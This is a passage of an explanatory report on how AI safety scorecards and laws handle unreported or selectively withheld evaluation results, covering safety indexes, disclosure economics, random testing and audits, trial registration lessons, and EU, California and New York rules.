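- The developer never ran the evaluation.
- The developer ran it and did not publish the result.
- The developer shared the result privately with a government. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that developers increasingly share information privately, and that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on this kind of disclosure.
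- The developer withheld the result because it could help someone cause harm. For example, a list of the steps in making a pathogen that a model explains well would be useful to the wrong reader.
- The developer does not have the information, or a contract forbids sharing it.
- The evaluation does not apply. Some companies use no human labour to create training data, so they have no working conditions to report for it.

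Outsiders often can't tell these reasons apart. An agency could help by confirming that it has received a result, even if it can't publish the details. Without such confirmation, a developer could withhold any embarrassing result by calling it hazardous.

Developers can often tell readers a lot about a model's risks by publishing their conclusions and leaving out dangerous details, such as how to make a weapon. For example, Meta reported that, before it added safeguards, its Muse Spark model reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats. It also described the kinds of tests behind that judgement.

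### How two current indexes treat silence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains. The overall scores ranged from 0.33 for Mistral to 2.66 for Anthropic.

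The published method has no fixed rule for missing evidence. The evidence sheets that the institute compiled for the experts mark tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks as "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. All three companies got an F for risk assessment, a grade they could also have got for running the tests badly.

The experts disagreed about how to treat missing evidence on whistleblowing. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. All three still got an F for governance and accountability, so they did not get the benefit of the doubt. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, even though the evidence included a documented case of retaliation, but other indicators in the domain may explain its higher grade.

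For current harms, the institute uses benchmarks from outside organisations, so developers can't avoid a bad result by withholding their own results. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F for risk assessment, but for current harms Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C-, DeepSeek a D- and Mistral an F. The current harms grades also reflect privacy, past incidents and military use, but they suggest that companies that disclose equally little can differ in safety.

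The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Its overall grade for each company combines the two and also counts some of the company's policy positions. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey, which five of the nine companies did. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable.

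The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies only on what they disclose. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a company that admits it doesn't pay its workers a living wage still gets the point for disclosing that.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. IBM got 95, and xAI and Midjourney each got 14. A company can get a point without disclosing the information if it states that it doesn't have it and names whoever does. It can generally also get one by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. Such explanations deserve credit in a disclosure grade, but they don't show that a model is safe.

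The index is less consistent about companies that don't take part. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. The researchers compiled reports from public sources for six of the others, including xAI and Anthropic, and left out the remaining ten. Nvidia, which declined to take part, therefore has no score, while xAI, which also sent no report, shares last place. Choosing the six for their importance is reasonable, but readers could easily forget the ten missing companies.

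The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the 2025 edition kept only 9 indicators unchanged. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new ones and made some of the others stricter. There is clearer evidence of declining disclosure at AI21 Labs, which published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

### Should readers assume the worst?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently analysed what buyers should conclude when a seller withholds information. In one model in Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product. If readers of a safety scorecard reason this way, developers should stop withholding results, through a process economists call unravelling.

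Suppose five developers have run the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, where higher is safer. Readers know the five scores but not which developer got which, and nobody can publish a false score.

1. If every developer stays silent, readers expect each one to have the average score of 50. The developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing.
2. Readers then know that the silent developers scored 50, 30 or 10, so they expect 30. The developer with 50 gains by publishing.
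3. The remaining two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes as well.
4. Readers can now work out that the last silent developer scored 10.

Developers leave many safety results unpublished, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must often fail. If they all held, readers in the invented example would assume that C had scored close to zero on Hard, and C's developer would gain by publishing the actual score of 5. Scorecards would then hardly need a rule for unreported results.

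### Why developers can stay silent

Preparing a result for publication and answering questions about it may take a lot of work. Suppose a developer will do this work only if publishing raises readers' estimate of its score by more than 15 points. In the third step, the developer with 30 would raise the estimate by only 10 points, so it would stay silent along with the developer with 10. The cost of running the test can also keep a developer silent, and the developer has to pay it before knowing the result.

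Readers may also not know whether a developer ran the test. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each of the five levels of safety, and only one of each pair has run the test. The five that haven't run it have no scores to publish, and their models would average 50. If the tested developers with scores of 30 and 10 also publish nothing, the average for all seven is about 41. Readers who reason perfectly will expect that score from any developer that publishes nothing, so the developers with 30 and 10 are better off hiding their results. Those with 50 or more still gain by publishing.

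B and C both lack a reported score on Hard, but B was never tested and C's developer is hiding a 5. If readers can't tell the two cases apart, their doubt about whether a low score is being hidden helps C and hurts B.

Readers may not be suspicious enough of missing information, even when they know the other side has it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game in which a sender had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld less favourable information. Receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. The amount senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average.

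AI buyers and regulators may be more experienced than the people who played the laboratory game, and have more at stake. But scorecard readers get little of the feedback that made receivers more sceptical, because they seldom find out what a missing result was. Policymakers should help customers understand what silence means, according to a VoxEU column that cites the experiment. A scorecard could do this by showing next to each missing result whether the developer was able to run the test.

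The argument also assumes that everyone agrees which results are bad. A high score on a hacking test may worry a regulator but impress customers who want to find weaknesses in their own software. And if customers don't care about a safety test, a developer loses little by leaving out the result. The interviewee's remark that evaluations are often run only for commercial or regulatory reasons suggests that this is common.

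### A zero, a blank, a range or a separate grade

A scorecard that counts an unreported evaluation as zero treats missing results as though unravelling were complete. As on a leaderboard, this removes most of the incentive to withhold scores, but it is unfair to models like B and to small developers that can't afford to run every test. It can also mislead readers into thinking that the model took the test and failed. A developer whose model scored zero has no reason to publish the result, since leaving it out gives the same score.

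Leaving the result blank makes no false claim, but the laboratory evidence suggests that readers will judge the missing result too generously. If the scorecard also averages the remaining results, the developer benefits from the omission.

A range from the worst possible average to the best is accurate, though often wide, and it lets readers make cautious decisions without guessing the missing score. Suppose Easy, Medium and Hard were safety tests and a buyer required an average of at least 60. A would pass with 65.0. C's average could be anywhere from 56.0 to 89.3, so the buyer could reject C until its developer published the missing result. This gives the developer much the same incentive to publish as recording a zero would, without falsely reporting that C scored zero.

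A separate disclosure grade can show that B's developer reported both tests it could have run, while C's reported two of three. The scorecard should not average this grade with the safety results, because a developer with poor safety and perfect disclosure could then get the same overall grade as one with good safety and poor disclosure.

All of these rules affect whether developers run tests. Suppose a developer has not yet run a test and thinks its model is equally likely to score 90, 70, 50, 30 or 10. If the scorecard gives untested models a neutral 50 and developers must publish every result, testing would also give the model 50 on average. The developer would pay for the test without expecting a higher score. If an untested model counts as zero instead, testing raises its expected score by 50 points.

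The safety grade should not penalize a developer more for hiding a result than for never running the test. Outsiders can rarely prove which happened, and a developer that fears a bad result could avoid the larger penalty by not running the test. If the scorecard's compilers know that a developer hid a result, they should record it in the disclosure grade.

Developers that publish unfavorable results should also score higher than those that publish nothing. The *AI Safety Index* seems to do this in at least one case. Meta disclosed that Muse Spark reached its "high risk" threshold before safeguards and got a D+ for risk assessment, while the companies with no reported tests got an F.

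The most useful scorecard would probably show a range for the safety score, a separate grade for disclosure and a reason for each gap. Results that a developer shared privately or withheld as hazardous could count towards the disclosure grade if a named outside body confirmed seeing them. They should narrow the safety range only if that body also published a conclusion, such as whether the model had passed a threshold.

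### Can capability scores predict safety?

Predictions could also narrow the ranges if capable models were reliably safer, or reliably more dangerous. This is most plausible for tests of dangerous capabilities. A model that is good at programming will probably also be good at hacking, because the skills overlap.

Developers can deliberately weaken the link between general capability and hacking ability. Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training while preserving its other abilities, and judged the model's cyber capabilities roughly similar to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. If such efforts succeed, an analyst who predicts hacking ability from general capability will overestimate it. The analyst could also underestimate it if a developer trains a model heavily on hacking.

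Capability seems a worse guide to how models behave. Stanford HAI reports hallucination rates for 26 models on a test of 6,000 factual questions. The rate is roughly how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted it didn't know.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 34% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 26% |

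GPT-5.4 is much more capable than GPT-5.4 mini, but their rates are nearly the same. Claude 4.5 Haiku has a much lower rate than the larger Opus 4.6. These are only six of the 26 models, so they don't show how strong the overall correlation is, but they show how wrong a guess could be for a particular model.

Results on one safety test may not predict results on even a slightly different one. The KaBLE benchmark tests whether models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. On questions about true beliefs, GPT-4o scored 98.2% and DeepSeek R1 scored over 90%. When a user stated a false belief in the first person, GPT-4o's score fell to 64.4% and DeepSeek R1's to 14.4%, leaving them 50 points apart.

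The same problem affects tests of resistance to misuse. Several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on the safety benchmark AILuminate under normal use, but every model tested did worse on prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Stanford HAI also cites studies in which training a model to improve on one aspect of responsible AI, such as privacy, made it worse on another, such as fairness, so a good score on one aspect could even be a sign that the model does worse on another.

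Wrong predictions about safety also tend to cost more than wrong predictions about capability. Suppose a test costs $10,000 to run, and a prediction of its result has a 5% chance of being seriously wrong. If a serious error about coding ability would cost a buyer $100,000, relying on the prediction costs $5,000 on average, less than running the test. If a serious error about safety would cause $10 million of harm, the average cost is $500,000, or 50 times the price of the test.

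A prediction that wrongly suggests a model is safe is also harder to correct than one that wrongly suggests it is unsafe. The developer has a reason to run the test and publish the result if the model wrongly appears unsafe, but not if it wrongly appears safe. In that case, people may discover the mistake only after the model has caused harm.

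## Can testing and reporting rules prevent selective gaps?

The methods so far are attempts to correct for results already missing from the score matrix. Rules set before testing can prevent some gaps and make others harmless. These rules can take the choice of tests away from developers, require tests to be chosen at random, or require developers to disclose which tests they ran.

### Fixing the tests in advance

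If an evaluator publishes a list of benchmarks before testing and runs all of them on every model, nobody can drop a benchmark because a model did badly on it. CAISI says it committed to its suite for DeepSeek V4 Pro this way, which makes its estimate of an eight-month lag harder to dismiss.

The published plan should name the benchmarks and fix their versions, the prompts, the budget for each task, the number of attempts, the treatment of failed runs and the weights. In the invented example, C's true average beats B's by 7.7 points when the three benchmarks count equally. With 70% of the weight on Hard and 15% on each of the others, B would lead 29.1 to 28.7. An evaluator who left the weights open could still choose which of the two ranked second.

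It also matters who runs the tests. If C's developer runs them, a fixed list makes it obvious that the Hard score is missing but doesn't reveal the score. Everyone sees the score of 5 if the evaluator runs the tests.

A more modest rule would let developers choose most of their tests if they all ran a few of the same ones. The shared tests would supply the overlap that item response theory needs and that developers' announcements mostly lack. Running them need not be expensive. The low-cost set that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found most useful for predicting other scores consists of GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot (a coding test), MATH-500 and AIME 2026. They chose these benchmarks for prediction, though, and a set meant to link models also needs tests that are neither too easy nor too hard for most models.

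A common set doesn't stop developers from being selective about benchmarks outside it. If the set contained only Easy and Medium, B would correctly rank below A, but C would still tie with A. The set should therefore include some tests that developers would rather skip.

### Assigning tests at random

Large educational surveys have more questions than any student could answer. For PISA 2012, the OECD arranged about 390 minutes of questions into 13 overlapping two-hour booklets and assigned them to students at random. Chance alone determined which questions a student didn't see, so the answers to those questions were missing completely at random (MCAR), and the OECD could still estimate each country's average.

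An evaluator could do the same with AI models, preferably by drawing questions from every benchmark instead of drawing whole benchmarks. Suppose Easy, Medium and Hard have 300 questions each, and the evaluator can run only 300 in total. B's true average across the three is 50. Testing B on one whole benchmark picked at random would give a score of 88, 50 or 12, with a typical (root mean square) error of 31 points. Testing it on 100 random questions from each benchmark would estimate the average with a standard error of about 2 points.

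Someone other than the developer should draw the test questions, because a developer could keep drawing until it got questions that suited its model. The draw should also come after the developer has finished training, so that nobody can prepare the model for those questions.

Random samples are less useful for finding rare failures than for estimating averages. If a model fails dangerously on only one of 1,000 tasks, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of missing that task. Safety evaluators may need to run the full set or search deliberately for failures.

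### Auditing the gaps

A random audit would measure how far unreported scores fall below their predictions. An auditor could do it in four steps:

1. List the empty cells that someone could still fill.
2. Predict each missing score and record the predictions before running anything.
3. Choose some of the cells at random and run those benchmarks.
4. Average the differences between the predicted and measured scores.

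C's predicted score on Hard is 27 and its measured score is 5, a shortfall of 22 points. If the auditor could also get a copy of B, B's measured score would match its predicted 12, and the average shortfall for the two models would be 11. Auditing only one of the two, chosen at random, would give an estimate of either 0 or 22, which equals 11 on average.

But subtracting 11 points from both predictions would give B a score of 1 and C a score of 16, and both would be wrong. The auditor should therefore treat withdrawn models like B separately.

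The audit can be small. If individual prediction errors have a standard deviation of about 8 points, an audit of 25 cells would measure the average shortfall with a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is precise enough to detect the shortfall of 5 to 7 points estimated earlier for developers who withhold every disappointing result. With four cells, the standard error would be 4 points, so a shortfall of that size could easily be due to chance.

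Differences in test set-up can cause score gaps, like the one between CAISI's and DeepSeek's results on SWE-bench Verified, that could look like selective reporting. The auditor should therefore also rerun a random sample of the benchmarks that developers reported. If the rerun scores were 3 points lower than the developers' figures, selection would account for about 19 points of C's 22-point shortfall.

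Auditors would also have to repeat the audit. Once a leaderboard lowers its predictions for missing scores by the measured shortfall, developers with mildly disappointing results gain by publishing them. The results that remain hidden are then worse on average than those in the first audit.

### Listing and registering evaluations

Developers could also publish a list of every evaluation they ran on a released model, including those whose scores they keep private. Readers still wouldn't know C's score on Hard, but they would know that its developer had one, so they could stop treating C's missing score like B's.

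Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that developers run the same benchmarks many times before a release, to track training, compare designs and choose which version to ship. A list of all those runs would be long and mostly useless. The rule could instead require developers to list only the runs of the released version and state how many other versions they tested on each benchmark. That count would help readers judge how much of a high score might be luck.

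Under registration, developers declare their tests, settings and main measures before they see any results, because a list written afterwards can leave things out. In 2005, leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law also requires many sponsors to post results on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of finishing the trial.

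*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) shows how a complete list of trials can reveal selective reporting. It compared published papers with the US Food and Drug Administration's files on 74 trials. The agency had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that made the results look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the agency had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

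Registering clinical trials has not ensured that their results are reported. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of the 4,209 trials with results due, and on time or late for 64%. They thought the likely reason was that regulators were not enforcing the law.

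Researchers who do publish often change what they report. In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five undisclosed new outcomes. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

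Registration may still have done some good. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, when researchers started registering these trials, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Afterwards, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed over those years, including the treatments given to the comparison groups, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

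AI developers could get round registration more easily than drug companies can. Enrolling hundreds of patients in secret is very hard, but a developer can run public benchmarks privately and then register only those on which its model did well. Registration would be most reliable for benchmarks whose organisers keep the questions private and score the answers themselves, because they can log every attempt. For other benchmarks, an auditor would need access to the developer's computing records.

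### A shared format for results

Even honestly reported results are hard to combine if everyone records them differently. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format and a public repository for evaluation results. Each record includes the model, benchmark, settings and source, and whether the developer, an independent party or the contributor ran the test. It also includes whether higher or lower scores are better, which prevents some of the mistakes that come from filling gaps with zeros.

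In one of their examples, evaluators had reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU because they used different evaluation software. The repository keeps both results and what is known about how each was produced. Contributors can correct or retract an accepted record but can't silently overwrite it, so a developer couldn't quietly replace an embarrassing score.

Records of individual answers can also show that a score is really a missing result. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM project. On one reasoning test, the official records for Pythia contained empty answers, which HELM had scored as zero. In the rerun, Pythia produced answers and scored low but above zero.

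The repository covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results, which would cover only about 0.4% of the possible model-benchmark pairs even if no pair appeared twice. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records include the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are), and 30% include the number of samples, which is needed to judge uncertainty.

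Participation is voluntary, so the repository contains only the results that people share. It would make C's scores of 95 and 73 easier to interpret but would not reveal C's unreported score of 5. A standard format would do more to prevent selective reporting if developers also had to submit an entry for each test whose results they chose not to publish.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now require or encourage developers of the most advanced models to disclose safety evaluations. None sets a fixed list of tests.

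| Rules | Results to disclose | Who receives them | Who chooses the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | All evaluation results relevant to systemic risks | The European AI Office; the public gets a summary at most | The developer, but the tests must be state of the art and cover four named risks |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The public; a state office gets summaries about internal use | The developer, under its own published framework |
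| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries | The public; a state office gets assessments of internal use | The developer, under its own framework |

The EU's code is voluntary, but regulators will assume that companies that follow it comply with the corresponding parts of the EU's AI Act, as the research centre CSET explains. Those parts took effect in August 2025. The AI Office can enforce them for new models from August 2026 and for older ones from August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

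According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the code must send the AI Office their evaluation results, an explanation of how they ran and scored each evaluation, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. The office can ask for more. Developers normally have to deliver all this by the model's release, and they can redact it only where national security law requires. They have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

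Signatories to the code can choose their methods, but they must assess risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed. The main loophole is the word "relevant", because a developer could decide that an unfavourable result isn't relevant. However, signatories must keep detailed records of the evaluations they carry out under the code for at least ten years, and the AI Office can ask to see them.

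California's law has been in force since January 2026. Its disclosure rules for risk assessments apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When these developers release a model, they must summarise the assessments they made under their own framework, the results, and how far third parties were involved.

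A developer that summarised only its good results might break the law's ban on materially misleading statements. But a summary need not list every score, and a test that isn't part of the framework need not appear at all. Developers can also redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they generally have to describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Describing redactions in this way is close to recording why each result is missing.

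New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's text requires nearly the same summaries as California's. The state opened its registration portal in November, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The portal registers developers, not planned evaluations. A new state office can write further rules and might later require more detail about tests.

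Suppose Hard tested whether a model refuses to help build weapons, and C scored 5. Under the EU code, the AI Office should receive that score. In California or New York, the public might learn only that the developer had tested the model's safeguards and found some weaknesses. If C's developer had never run Hard, the AI Office could ask whether its other tests were good enough, while California could ask whether the developer had followed its own framework. None of the three sets of rules requires developers to publish results on mathematics, coding or other ordinary capabilities.

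People disagree about whether the American approach is enough. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A list of benchmarks written into a statute would go out of date quickly, but lawmakers could let an agency revise the list every few months, or require developers to name every test they ran without telling them which to run.

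### Costs and objections

Testing every model on every benchmark would be expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating only the evaluations in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding agent tests, repeated runs and human graders. Random samples and audits would cost much less, but a developer that pays its own auditor can pressure the auditor. A government could fund audits with a fee like New York's. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), large developers can't operate frontier models in the state without filing a disclosure statement and "paying the required share".

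A fixed suite also becomes less useful over time. Its questions can leak into training data, and models may improve until they all score close to 100%. Even without a leak, developers can train their models for the kinds of tasks in the suite. That is fine if the tasks represent skills people want, but scores may then rise faster than general ability.

Private questions slow this down but reduce outside scrutiny, so some leaderboards compromise. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* reports that MedHELM, a medical leaderboard, uses 14 public benchmarks, 14 private ones and 7 that require approval to use. The survey also warns that closed leaderboards can make it harder for small laboratories to get recognition. An evaluator could instead keep a large private pool of questions, draw a new sample for each round and publish the old questions afterwards. Some questions would have to stay private and carry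 over between rounds to keep scores from different years comparable.

Hazardous details are a good reason for a developer to send results to a regulator instead of the public, but not to hide that it ran the test. A developer can normally say that it ran a biological-weapons evaluation without helping anyone build a weapon.

Independent testing also depends on access. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model can refuse access, limit the number of questions or withdraw the model. Signatories to the EU code promise free access for an adequate number of independent evaluators after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days.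 But developers write the criteria for choosing those evaluators, so a random audit would need a stronger right of access that let the auditor choose both the model and the test.
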